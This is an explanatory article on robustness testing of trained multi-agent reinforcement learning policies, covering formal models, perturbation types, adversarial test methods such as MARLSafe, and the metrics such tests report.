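# Robustness testing of trained multi-agent reinforcement learning policies

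## What is a trained multi-agent policy, and what does it mean to test its robustness?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a warehouse robot, a traffic signal or a unit in a video game. At each time step, it receives an observation, which usually covers only part of the environment, and takes an action. The environment then changes and produces a reward, a number that scores the step. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to end. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that determines an agent's next action from what it has observed. Training adjusts the policies to increase the return.

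Robustness testing takes place after training. The tester keeps the trained policies fixed and measures how they perform when a sensor drifts, a motor jams, a message is lost or a teammate misbehaves. Any such departure from training conditions is called a perturbation. Most training takes place in simulators where these problems rarely occur, so a high return in training is weak evidence of how the team will behave when they do.

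A small example shows most of what is specific to teams. Three robots stand around a crate, and each can lift or wait. The team earns 10 if robot 1 and at least one other robot lift, and 0 otherwise. Robot 1 is essential because it holds the only handle that bears the weight, while robots 2 and 3 are interchangeable. Training would very likely produce a policy under which all three lift, for a return of 10.

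### The formal model

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines it by nine components.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the lifting task |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of agents, n in number | the three robots |
| S | the possible states of the environment, with a distribution b₀ over starting states | where crate and robots are, and which motors work |
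| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i; one action per agent makes a joint action **a** | lift or wait |
| T(s, **a**, s′) | the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′ | how likely the crate is to rise |
| R(s, **a**) | the reward, the same for the whole team | 10 or 0 |
| Oᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | the view from robot i's camera |
| O(**o**, **a**, s′) | the probability of joint observation **o** after **a** has led to s′ | how reliably the cameras show the crate |
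| H | the horizon, or number of steps in an episode | 1 |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight | 1 |

With discounting, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The shared reward makes the problem cooperative. If each agent has its own reward function, as in a competitive game, the usual model is a stochastic game. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Liu and Tang, 2023) uses stochastic games as its general framework.

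Each agent in a Dec-POMDP acts without seeing the state. Its local policy πᵢ maps its local history hᵢ, the record of its own past actions and observations, to an action. The joint policy π is the set of all local policies. Many implementations use a recurrent network to keep a running summary of the history. This matters for testing because one false sensor reading can stay in the summary and influence actions after the sensor has recovered. Policies that use only the latest observation avoid this problem, but Amato notes that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

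Finding the best joint policy is extremely hard. A single-agent decision process with a visible state can be solved in time polynomial in its size, but a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, so the effort to solve it in practice grows roughly doubly exponentially. By Amato's count, an agent has |Aᵢ| to the power |Oᵢ|ᴴ deterministic policies. If the lifting task ran for three steps with two possible observations per robot, each robot would have 2⁸ = 256 policies and the team would have 256³, or nearly 17 million. Training algorithms therefore approximate, producing policies that do well in the situations visited during training, with no guarantee of how they perform in others.

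### Training together, acting alone

Most cooperative teams learn through centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant paradigm for cooperative MARL. During training, the algorithm may use information that no single agent will have at execution, such as the true state or the other agents' actions. After training, each agent acts only on its own history.

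The central quantity in training is the Q-value, Q(**h**, **a**), which is the expected return if the team takes joint action **a** after joint history **h** and then follows its policy. In the lifting task, the Q-value is 10 if all three robots lift and 0 if robot 1 waits while the others lift. Four algorithms recur in the testing literature, and they differ mainly in how they use Q-values.

- **VDN** (value decomposition networks) trains one small value function per agent so that the sum of these functions approximates the joint Q-value. In execution, each agent takes the action with the highest value in its own function.
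- **QMIX** replaces the sum with a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, so that the joint value never falls when one agent's value rises. The best joint action then consists of each agent's own best action, and the agents can do without the mixing network after training.
- **MADDPG** (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions such as thrust or steering angle, and trains a separate policy network for each agent. A centralised critic, a network that estimates the Q-value from the information and actions of all agents, supplies the direction in which to adjust each policy.
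- **MAPPO** (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) trains policies that assign probabilities to actions, using a centralised critic to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. It limits how much each update gains by making an action more or less probable, which keeps learning stable.

The policy under test consists of the local policies of all the agents in the team, with their weights frozen after training. It does not include the critic or mixing network, and a tester may not have access to either.

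### The four choices behind a robustness figure

A robustness test can be written as a function F(π, Δ, b, m), where π is the frozen policy. The perturbation set Δ contains every change the test may make to observations, actions, messages, the environment's dynamics or other agents. The budget b limits the perturbation, for example by capping the change to any sensor reading or the number of agents affected. The metric m defines the quantity reported, including whether it is an average over perturbations or the worst case. The result measures robustness, which is how much of its nominal (unperturbed) performance the policy keeps while the perturbation is present.

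Suppose the perturbation in the lifting task is a dead motor and the budget is one robot. If the test disables a robot at random, the team earns 0 when it disables robot 1 and 10 in the other two cases, for an average of 20/3, or about 6.7. If the test always disables robot 1, the team earns 0. Both figures are correct for the same policy, which keeps two thirds of its nominal return on average and none in the worst case. With a budget of two robots, the average and worst case are both 0, because disabling any pair either disables robot 1 or leaves it without a helper.

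Real tests show the same dependence. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a QMIX team of eight units for a combat game, then perturbed one unit's observation at each step, changing no component by more than 0.1. The team won 90% of its games without perturbation and 94% under random noise, a difference of about one game in the 32 they ran. It won 32% when an adversary, a procedure that chooses perturbations to lower the team's performance, selected both the unit and the change. The policy, the size limit and the number of units affected at each step were the same in both perturbed runs. The team therefore withstood sensor errors of up to 0.1 when they were random, but not when an adversary chose them.

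Robustness figures from different studies are therefore seldom directly comparable. Even within one study, two policies tested by the same method may have faced different situations, because many methods tailor their test cases to the policy being tested. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this tailoring as common in policy testing and notes that it is unclear to what extent the resulting cases can be used to test other policies.

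### Why single-agent tests are not enough

Many methods for testing a single trained agent already existed when work on teams began. Applying them to each team member in turn is a sensible start for some purposes, but it misses several things.

One agent's error can spread to its teammates. Suppose a false reading sends an agent the wrong way. Its teammates have accurate sensors, but they now see a formation that rarely or never occurred in training, and their own policies may respond badly. Their actions change the state again, and the effects can continue through the episode. A test that checks only whether the first agent chose the wrong action can miss most of the damage.

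Conversely, a bad individual action can leave the team unharmed. If robot 3 waits, it has made a mistake by any individual standard, but the crate still rises. Zhou and Liu tested a team of eight identical units trained by QMIX, using an attack that pushes a unit away from its normal action without regard to the consequences for the team. Attacking one randomly chosen unit per step lowered the win rate only from 97% to 90%, while attacking two lowered it to 42%. The team's redundancy compensated for most of the harm from one unit's errors, but not for the harm from two. This doesn't hold for every such team, since a VDN team's win rate in the same setting fell from 100% to 68% with only one unit under attack.

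So the tester has to decide whom to perturb. The agents whose observations, messages or actions a test perturbs are its victim agents, and the most informative victim is the critical agent: the one whose wrong action would cost the team most at a given moment. For a joint action **a**, the cost of agent i going wrong is

Q(**h**, **a**) − min Q(**h**, aᵢ′, **a**₋ᵢ),

where the minimum runs over the actions aᵢ′ that agent i could take and **a**₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone else. In the lifting task, this cost is 10 for robot 1 and 0 for each of the others, so robot 1 is critical. But suppose robot 3 has already broken down. Now the team needs robot 2 as well, and robots 1 and 2 each have a cost of 10. The critical agent is a feature of the moment and can change from one step to the next, which is why a test with a fixed list of victims can miss it.

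The formula needs Q-values for joint actions that a well-trained team would hardly ever take, and training gives unreliable estimates of these. Zhou and Liu point out that centralised training estimates values on the assumption that all agents act optimally, which a perturbation violates. The form of the value function can add to the error. For instance, VDN adds up the agents' values, and a sum cannot express the lifting task. The total stays at 10 when either robot 2 or robot 3 alone stops lifting, so in a sum neither robot's action could make any difference, and the total would also be 10 when both stop, whereas the true value is 0. The closest sum, fitted by least squares to all eight joint actions, correctly gives 10 when everyone lifts, so the policy looks perfect. But it gives 7.5 when robot 2 fails, where the true value is 10, and 5 when robots 2 and 3 both fail, where the true value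 is 0. QMIX can represent the task exactly, because it allows any non-decreasing function of the agents' values and the lifting reward never falls when another robot lifts.

Zhou and Liu avoided the problem by learning a new joint value function from the frozen team's play, with some random actions mixed in. On the map with three units of one type and five of another, a VDN team won 42% of its games under an attack guided by VDN's own values, but only 6% under one guided by the newly learned values. Testing with only the first attack would have greatly overstated the team's robustness.

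Finally, the number of possible tests makes exhaustive testing feasible only for toy problems. Eight agents with ten actions each have 10⁸ joint actions at every step. There are 28 ways to choose two victims among eight agents. If a test has one victim per step and the victim can change at each of 50 steps, there are 8⁵⁰ possible sequences of victims, a 46-digit number, even before counting the possible perturbations. Practical tests therefore search only some of the possibilities, and their results depend on the quality of the search.

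### How testing differs from robust training and from verification

Robust training changes the policy by exposing the agents to noise, faults or an adversary while they learn, or by adding a term to the training objective, in the hope that the resulting policy will cope better. A robustness test may use the same adversary, but it measures the policy without changing its weights. If developers then train on the failures the test finds, they get a new policy, and the old measurement no longer applies.

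Policies trained for robustness still need to be tested. Wang and Xie (2026) argue in *FairTest* that methods that train for fairness, meaning how evenly rewards are distributed among the agents, act only on the states visited in training, so they can neither prevent nor detect unfair episodes elsewhere. The argument applies to robustness with little change. For example, a team trained to withstand noisy cameras has been prepared only for the kinds of noise its trainers thought of.

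In its simplest form, formal verification takes a policy network, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, and proves whether any input in X leads to an output in Y. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. X contains every lidar reading within a stated distance of the true one, and the forbidden output is "forward". A proof that no reading in X produces "forward" also covers readings that nobody would have tested. A proof that puts a lower bound on performance for every perturbation within a stated budget is called a certificate. Testing can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but it cannot provide a certificate, because a search that finds no failure may have missed one.

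Proving robustness is computationally hard, and even the one-step problem is NP-hard for common types of network. For the related task of mapping every input that leads to an unsafe action, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds on VCAS, a small aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, while a probabilistic method covered about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. One-step proofs also ignore later steps, and Marzari and colleagues stress that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an accident because small errors add up. Some methods analyze the policy and its environment over time, but they scale much worse and need a model of the environment.

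Verification is still largely an open problem for teams. Marzari and colleagues propose counting a violation whenever at least one agent can be made to break the required property, which lets a verifier check the agents separately and in parallel. They also ask when separate checks are enough to verify the team, and the lifting task suggests why that is hard to answer. "Robot 1 lifts" is a property of one robot, but "robot 2 or robot 3 lifts" depends on both. Requiring each of them to always lift would flag harmless cases where only one does.

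Two recent approaches narrow the problem. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, verifies trained agents that take turns, as in a board game. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) replaces the neural policies with decision trees that imitate them, then checks the trees. The proof covers the trees, and whether it holds for the networks depends on how closely the two agree, which must also be measured. For neural teams of any size, testing is currently the main source of evidence.

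### Testbeds and fields of use

Most of that evidence comes from a few simulated environments. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one combat unit with a limited field of view, and the team must defeat an opposing force. The Multi-Agent Particle Environments are simple two-dimensional worlds of moving bodies, including one where three predators chase one prey. Google Research Football simulates football matches, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses it to look for situations where trained teams make strategic mistakes, some of them caused by overfitting to the opponents they trained against. In Overcooked, cooks in a cramped kitchen must prepare and serve dishes together, so researchers often use it to test how an agent copes with an unfamiliar partner.

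The extent to which such policies are used outside simulation is less clear than the introductions of many papers suggest. Zhou and colleagues listed nine areas of application in 2023, from transport and drones to finance and education. Wang and Xie write that MARL teams are deployed in traffic signal control, warehouses, energy management, video streaming and financial trading. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in general, found that field applications outside games, language models and robotics are rare and that few are adequately documented.

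*Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sets the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, through 67 controllers. It started in March 2024 and made about 35 million decisions in its first six months. The learned policies set the limits up to 98% of the time, and hand-built safety guards overrode them the rest of the time. Drivers therefore encountered the policies and the guards together, so a robustness figure for the policies alone would describe only part of the system.

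Other work is at an earlier stage. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) moved a driving policy for connected vehicles from simulation to a digital twin and then to a physical testbed without retraining it. Performance dropped, partly because the hardware's control software was built differently from the simulator's and partly because the surroundings became more realistic. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) evaluates path-finding policies with 10,000 agents on warehouse, parcel-sorting and city layouts. A related system from MIT and Symbotic uses a single network to prioritize robots and a conventional planner to route them. According to MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly*, it raised throughput by about 25% in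 simulation but is still far from use in a real warehouse.

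## What can be perturbed, and how is each perturbation modelled?

A tester can perturb any part of the loop from observation to action to the environment's next state. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit organised around perturbations to observations, actions and the environment. In a team, a tester can also perturb any messages the agents exchange and the behaviour of an agent's teammates.

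| Point of entry | Model | What the budget limits | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | agent i receives oᵢ + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | the size of the error | a drifting distance sensor |
| Action | agent i follows (1 − ε)πᵢ + επ̂ᵢ | how often the disturbing policy π̂ᵢ acts | a controller that glitches |
| Dynamics | T(s, **a**, s′) becomes T(s, **a**, s′; ξ), with ξ in a set Ξ | the range of physical parameters ξ | a heavier load |
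| Message | m becomes m + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, or goes missing with probability q | the size of the error or the rate of loss | radio interference |
| Another agent | πⱼ becomes π̂ⱼ | the number of agents replaced | a hijacked drone |

### Observations

An observation perturbation changes what an agent perceives without changing the world itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) models this as a state-adversarial decision process, in which an adversary makes the agent see ν(s) instead of the true state s. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024) uses the same model for sensor faults, treating the adversary as part of the environment rather than as an attacker.

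The usual limit on ν(s) is a norm ball, the set of all s′ with ‖s′ − s‖ ≤ ε. How large a perturbation ε allows depends on the norm. The L∞ norm measures only the largest change, so ε = 0.05 lets every feature of the observation move by 0.05 at once. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. Moving each of 100 features by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 0.5, so ε = 0.05 is a far tighter limit under L2.

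Robust Gymnasium offers two types of random noise, uniform noise, which has hard limits, and Gaussian noise, which has none. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a feature by more than 0.1 about a third of the time, so it is not comparable to an adversary capped at 0.1.

### Actions

The table's formula for actions comes from *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which compares 13 kinds of perturbation. The formula mixes the trained policy's probability distribution over actions with that of a disturbing policy. With ε = 0.2, the disturbing policy chooses the action in one step out of five on average, and the trained policy chooses it otherwise.

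*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) also provides a version that blends the actions, so that the environment receives αa + (1 − α)ā, where a is the agent's action and ā the adversary's. Suppose a drone's policy chooses a thrust of +1, the adversary chooses −1, and the adversary's weight is 0.2. Mixing the policies gives full reverse thrust in one step out of five, while blending the actions gives a thrust of 0.6 at every step. The average thrust is 0.6 in both cases, but mixing resembles a controller that occasionally glitches, and blending resembles a weak motor. A policy that copes with one could easily crash under the other. Blending requires continuous actions, since discrete actions such as "lift" and "wait" can't be averaged.

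### Dynamics

When a test perturbs the dynamics, the agents see correctly and carry out the actions they choose, but the environment responds differently than in training. For example, a crate may be heavier or the floor more slippery. The simplest way to model this is to vary the simulator's physical parameters.

RRLS, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, supplies standard test ranges for six simulated robots, each controlled by a single agent. The four-legged Ant's torso has a mass of 0.33 in training and 0.1 to 3.0 in testing, or about a third to nine times the training value. The HalfCheetah's torso has a mass of 6.36 in training and 0.1 to 7.0 in testing. This range includes much lighter torsos but hardly any heavier ones, so a good score is weak evidence that a policy can handle extra load. A second group of tests applies forces to the torso, legs or feet instead.

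The suite lays a uniform grid over up to three parameters, runs the policy at every grid point, and supports both average and worst-case scores. Ten values for each of three parameters would make 1,000 environments. Zouitine and colleagues used the grid to compare training methods on five of the robots. They scaled the scores so that ordinary training gets 0 and M2TD3, a method that trains against unfavourable parameters, gets 1. Domain randomisation, which draws new parameters for each training episode, scored 1.68 on average across the grid but only 0.52 in the worst case. RARL, which trains against an adversary that applies forces, did worse than ordinary training on average (−0.30) but better in the worst case (0.33). The results varied widely between training runs, and for one robot this spread was several times larger than the difference between the methods.

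Li and colleagues apply the approach to teams. They draw 50 environments at random from the permitted ranges and report the worst result, which can miss rare failures. Fifty uniform draws have a 92% chance of including one from the worst 5% of environments, but only about a 40% chance of including one from the worst 1%.

Their list of parameters also mixes different kinds of change. Electricity demand and the maximum acceleration of a vehicle belong to the environment. The penalty for a collision is part of the reward, so changing it alters a frozen policy's score but not its behaviour. The probability of sampling from the store of past experience is a training setting and should have no effect on a frozen policy. In the power-grid task, the lower voltage limit ranges from 0.65 to 1.25 and the upper limit from 0.705 to 1.305. If the two were drawn independently, the lower limit would exceed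 the upper one about 41% of the time, and no policy could satisfy both. A tester has to check that success is possible in each environment in the set.

#### Robust Markov games

A more general model of uncertain dynamics is the robust Markov game, a stochastic game whose transition probabilities can take any values within an uncertainty set around their nominal values. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) credits the idea to Kardeş and colleagues in 2011 and extends it to uncertain observations and actions.

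Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, define the set by total variation distance. For every state and joint action, a permitted distribution P over next states must satisfy

½ Σ |P(s′) − P⁰(s′)| ≤ σᵢ,

where P⁰ is the nominal distribution and σᵢ is the radius for agent i. In words, at most σᵢ of the probability may move from some outcomes to others. The robust value of a joint policy for agent i is the lowest expected return over all permitted dynamics. This is the quantity that a worst-case test of a frozen policy tries to estimate.

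In the lifting task, suppose the crate always rises when all three robots lift. A radius of 0.1 lets the lift fail with probability 0.1, which reduces the expected return from 10 to 9. A radius that looks small for one step can have a large effect over an episode. If a job required ten successful lifts in a row, the worst-case chance of completing it would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Each agent can have its own radius and its own worst case, so Shi and colleagues describe the game as one between n agents and n "natural adversaries". If the agents share a reward and a radius, as in a simple cooperative team, the n worst cases coincide and one adversary is enough. In a constructed example of a competitive game, a fisherman and a law enforcement agency interact in two cities that differ only in one parameter, which is 0.049 in the first and 0.051 in the second. The equilibrium policies learned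 in the first city lead to 100 punishments and the loss of the fisherman's licence, while those learned in the second lead to no punishment. The example compares policies trained separately in each city rather than moving a frozen policy between them, but it shows that a tiny error in a simulator can have a large effect on the policies learned in it.

The theory also suggests basing the budget on data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) interprets the uncertainty set as all transition probabilities that are plausible given the available data, so a team that has logged thousands of real lifts could justify a smaller radius than one that has logged ten. Another option is the contamination model in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where any other distribution can replace a fraction R of the nominal distribution. This model has the same form as the mixture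 used for actions.

Rectangularity is a common assumption that makes these sets easier to analyze but less realistic. It lets the adversary choose the worst dynamics separately for every state and joint action. That is reasonable for gusts of wind, but a robot's torso cannot weigh 0.1 at one step and 3.0 at the next. Zouitine and colleagues distinguish a static model, which fixes the parameters for the whole episode, from a dynamic one, which lets an adversary change them at each step. A static test is appropriate for an unknown load and a dynamic test for weather. The two models give the same result under rectangularity, but most real problems do not satisfy it.

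#### What the toolkits can test

Robust Gymnasium is broader than RRLS. It has more than 60 tasks, including 12 in which several agents jointly control one robot, and it can combine perturbations of observations, actions and the environment. It can raise gravity from its normal 9.81 m/s² to nearly 20 m/s², vary the wind or lengthen a robot's limbs. These changes can apply throughout an episode or intermittently.

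Only some of the results from Gu and colleagues test frozen policies. They separate "post-training" disruption, which begins only after training, from "in-training" disruption, which is present in both phases. Their experiments on teams, which use MAPPO and a simpler algorithm called IPPO, involve in-training disruption. Performance fell when they added noise to observations, actions or rewards, and fell less when the noise affected only some of the agents. Since the agents had learned under that noise, these results measure how well training works under noise. Gu and colleagues also report post-training results for a policy trained without noise on a single-agent version of HalfCheetah. Its performance dropped quickly as the noise increased.

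*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, calls both toolkits promising but young, with limited adoption so far.

### Messages and other agents

An agent receives messages as input, so a norm ball can model a garbled message just as it models a false sensor reading. A lost message needs a separate model, because losing a message may change the input much more than a small error in its content would.

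Replacing another agent is the extreme case of perturbing actions, with ε = 1 for that agent. The replacement might be broken, hostile or simply unfamiliar, and it can harm its teammates only through its actions.

### Scope, strength and access

The same formula can produce mild or severe tests, depending partly on how many agents are perturbed and how often. Li and colleagues perturb either all agents with ε = 0.1 or one agent with ε = 0.2. In a team of eight, the first setting disturbs more actions despite its smaller ε, averaging 0.8 per step compared with 0.2 for the second. Gu and colleagues found that perturbing a single-agent robot every 50 steps did more damage than perturbing it every 100. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023) refines the budget by giving every pair of attacker and victim its own cost, which can reflect that some agents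 are harder to reach than others.

The strength of a perturbation depends on how the test chooses it. Li and colleagues use three levels:

- **Random** perturbations take no account of the policy. Examples are Gaussian noise and random actions.
- **Greedy** perturbations do as much damage as possible at the current step. For observations, the adversary looks for the error that most changes the agent's action probabilities. For actions, it picks the one with the lowest Q-value, or the one the policy considers least likely if there are no Q-values.
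- **Learned** perturbations come from an adversary that has itself been through reinforcement learning, with the aim of reducing the team's return over the whole episode. It can accept a small loss of damage now to cause more later.

Even a learned adversary may miss the worst case. An adversary may also choose its victims, as Zhou and Liu's did.

These levels require different access. Adding random noise requires only the ability to run the policy. Greedy attacks on observations usually use the network's gradients, which makes them white-box tests. A learned adversary can treat the policy as a black box but needs many training episodes, normally in a simulator. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) gives its hostile teammate the true state and reward during training, but only its own observations during the attack. The attacker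 cannot alter what other agents observe or choose which agent to control. Failures found under such restrictions are more worrying for security than failures that require full access to every network.

### The first test from several directions

In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced MARLSafe, the first framework to test cooperative teams at more than one point of entry. They argued that an attacker can choose the weakest point, so a team is robust only if it withstands attacks on all of them. MARLSafe has a state test, an action test and a reward test.

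They applied it to QMIX and MAPPO on two SMAC maps against the game's hardest built-in opponent. On 2s3z, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. On 11m, each side has eleven Marines. Each result comes from 32 episodes.

The state test changes observations by the fast gradient sign method:

ν(s) = s − ε · sign(∇ₛ Q(s, a*)).

Here a* is the action the agent would normally take, and Q(s, a*) is the network's output for it. The gradient shows which way to move each feature to make that action look worse, and the method moves each feature that way by the full budget of ε = 0.05. For the action test, Guo and colleagues froze the policies of all agents but one, the "traitor", and trained it to make the team lose, using only its own observations.

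| Map | Algorithm | Wins, no perturbation | Wins, state test | Wins, one traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | QMIX | 96.88% | 9.38% | 0% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 100% | 65.62% | 0% |
| 11m | QMIX | 100% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 11m | MAPPO | 100% | 31.25% | 0% |

Guo and colleagues write that the state test reduced the win rates of both algorithms to below 15%, but their table shows this only for QMIX. MAPPO still won 21 of 32 games on 2s3z and 10 of 32 on 11m. This difference between QMIX and MAPPO is the main evidence that the two are not equally fragile. Guo and colleagues hypothesise that it comes from the centralised part of training, since the agents' own networks have the same structure in both algorithms.

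In replays of the state test, the agents still appeared to fight, but their actions were chaotic and poorly coordinated. The traitor, by contrast, hid behind the team until the others had died, then walked forward and was killed.

The traitor results combine two effects, because a traitor sabotages its team and also leaves it one fighter short. Guo and colleagues point out that ten Marines trained by MARL beat eleven computer-controlled ones almost every time, which suggests that losing a fighter is not the main problem. However, those ten had trained as a team of ten. A cleaner control would keep the same frozen teammates and replace the traitor with a unit that does nothing.

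#### Why the reward test is different

For the reward test, Guo and colleagues trained new teams while reversing the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in each episode. All four teams won 0% of their games. Rewards in SMAC are highest when enemies take damage or die, so the reversal punished the agents for fighting well, and they learned to run away.

This result applies to training. Changing the reward does not affect how an already trained policy behaves, because a frozen policy chooses actions from its observations and does not use the reward. If someone reversed every reward during a test episode, the agents would behave exactly as before, and only the recorded score would change. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists reward attacks alongside attacks on states, observations and actions, which makes sense for agents that are still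 learning.

### Does a budget correspond to a possible fault?

The size of the error that a perturbation budget of 0.05 allows depends on the feature. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), an agent observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of each unit in view, all scaled by their maximum values. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the environment divides distance by the sight range of 9, so a change of 0.05 is 0.45 map units. According to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022), a Stalker has 80 hit points and a Zealot 100, so the same change in health is 4 or 5 hit points, less than half the damage of one Stalker shot. A real sensor could plausibly make errors of this size.

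Perturbing other features this way is harder to justify. *SMAClite* (2023) describes unit type as a one-hot code, with a 1 for the correct type and a 0 for every other. Changing two entries by 0.05 produces a unit that is 0.95 Stalker and 0.05 Zealot, which does not exist in the game. A realistic error would be to mistake a Stalker for a Zealot, but that changes two entries by 1 each, far outside the budget. A unit that is dead or out of sight appears as a row of zeros, so the budget can give a dead unit a little health but is too small to model a sensor missing a living one.

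Errors can also make the observed values contradict each other. Suppose an enemy is 0.3 sight ranges to the east and 0.4 to the north, so it is 0.5 away. An adversary can stay within the budget and report 0.35 east, 0.45 north and a distance of 0.45. The first two numbers imply a distance of 0.57, so no position on the map matches the report.

This objection predates the tests of MARL teams. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) finds few concrete security scenarios in which someone attacking an image classifier would be limited to changes that are small in a norm. It urges researchers to adopt realistic rules for the attacker or give another reason for studying small perturbations. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) makes a related criticism of fixed budgets for control policies. Because a policy is more sensitive in some states and to some features,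 a fixed budget is too restrictive in some places and too damaging in others. The paper proposes limits that vary with the state and feature and are tied to a tolerated loss of return. These limits relate the budget to performance but do not show that a sensor could produce the error. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) abandons the norm limit and generates realistic-looking images whose content has changed, which is closer to mistaking one unit for another.

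The main reply is that worst-case tests expose faults whatever their cause. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) considers a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a search for the worst case might find it. If a small, meaningless change makes a team lose, its decisions also depend on details that should not matter, and errors that occur in practice may trigger the same weakness.

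The reply justifies looking for worst cases, but it does not justify every perturbation set. Unlike the one-in-a-billion failure, a unit that is 5% Zealot can never occur. A failure on an impossible input is a reason to investigate, but only a failure on a possible input shows that the deployed team is at risk. A successful defence is easier to interpret, because a team that withstands every error in a norm ball also withstands the realistic ones inside it. The team may still fail when it misses units or mistakes their types, since those errors lie outside the ball.

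A tester can keep the worst-case search but make the set of allowed perturbations more realistic. For SMAC, the adversary could move an enemy's apparent position and recalculate the distance to match, change health by whole hit points, switch a unit's type completely, and sometimes delete a visible unit. It would then have fewer ways to defeat the policy, but each would correspond to an error that could occur.

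## Which quantities should a test report?

Each test episode produces a record of rewards and events, and the tester has to reduce thousands of these records to a few numbers. The table lists the usual choices. J(π, u) is the expected return of policy π under perturbation u, and J₀ is the policy's nominal return. The last column uses the earlier lifting task, where the crate rises only if robot 1 and at least one other robot lift. In this example, one robot, chosen at random, has a dead motor.

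| Quantity | Definition | Lifting task |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | average of J(π, u) over the perturbation set, weighted by how likely each u is | 6.7 |
| Worst-case return | lowest J(π, u) in the perturbation set | 0 |
| Tail average | average over the worst fraction α of cases | 5 for the worst two thirds |
| Share of nominal performance kept | J(π, u) / J₀, averaged or in the worst case | 67% on average |
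| Win rate | share of episodes that reach the goal | 67% |
| Failure rate | share of episodes that score below the failure threshold | 33% |
| Regret | J(π_ref, u) − J(π, u) for a reference policy π_ref | 0 against the best possible team |
| Safety violation rate | share of episodes with an unsafe event, such as a collision | needs a separate record of events |
| Performance curve | any of these plotted against the budget | average return of 10, 6.7 and 0 with zero, one and two dead motors |

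### Averages, worst cases and tails

Calculating an expected return requires a probability for every perturbation, which a perturbation set alone does not supply. Many testers weight all perturbations equally. *UACER* (2025), which trains single agents against an adversary, reports both the average return over a range of masses and friction coefficients and the return against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished policy. The average describes how well the policy copes with ordinary variation, while the return against the adversary estimates how much damage a well-informed opponent could do.

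A policy can have a high mean and median return and still fail badly under one perturbation. Suppose policy A gets a return of 9 under nine perturbations and 0 under a tenth, while policy B gets 7 under all ten. A has the higher mean (8.1 against 7) and the higher median (9 against 7), but its worst case is 0 and B's is 7. The better choice depends on how likely the tenth perturbation is and how much harm a return of 0 would do.

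A reported worst-case return is only the lowest the tester found, so the true worst case may be lower. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested each of their single-agent policies against 2,328 learned attackers, where earlier work typically used 30 to 200. The training settings that produced the strongest attackers against one algorithm often produced weak ones against another, so a small, fixed set of attackers can make a policy look more robust than it is. The term "worst-case return" is also used for an estimate from the training method's own value calculations, which is not a test result. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) separates this estimate from the return the learned policy gets when it actually runs in the perturbed environments.

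The tail average, also known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), lies between the mean and the minimum. For returns, it is

CVaR_α = E[R | R ≤ q_α],

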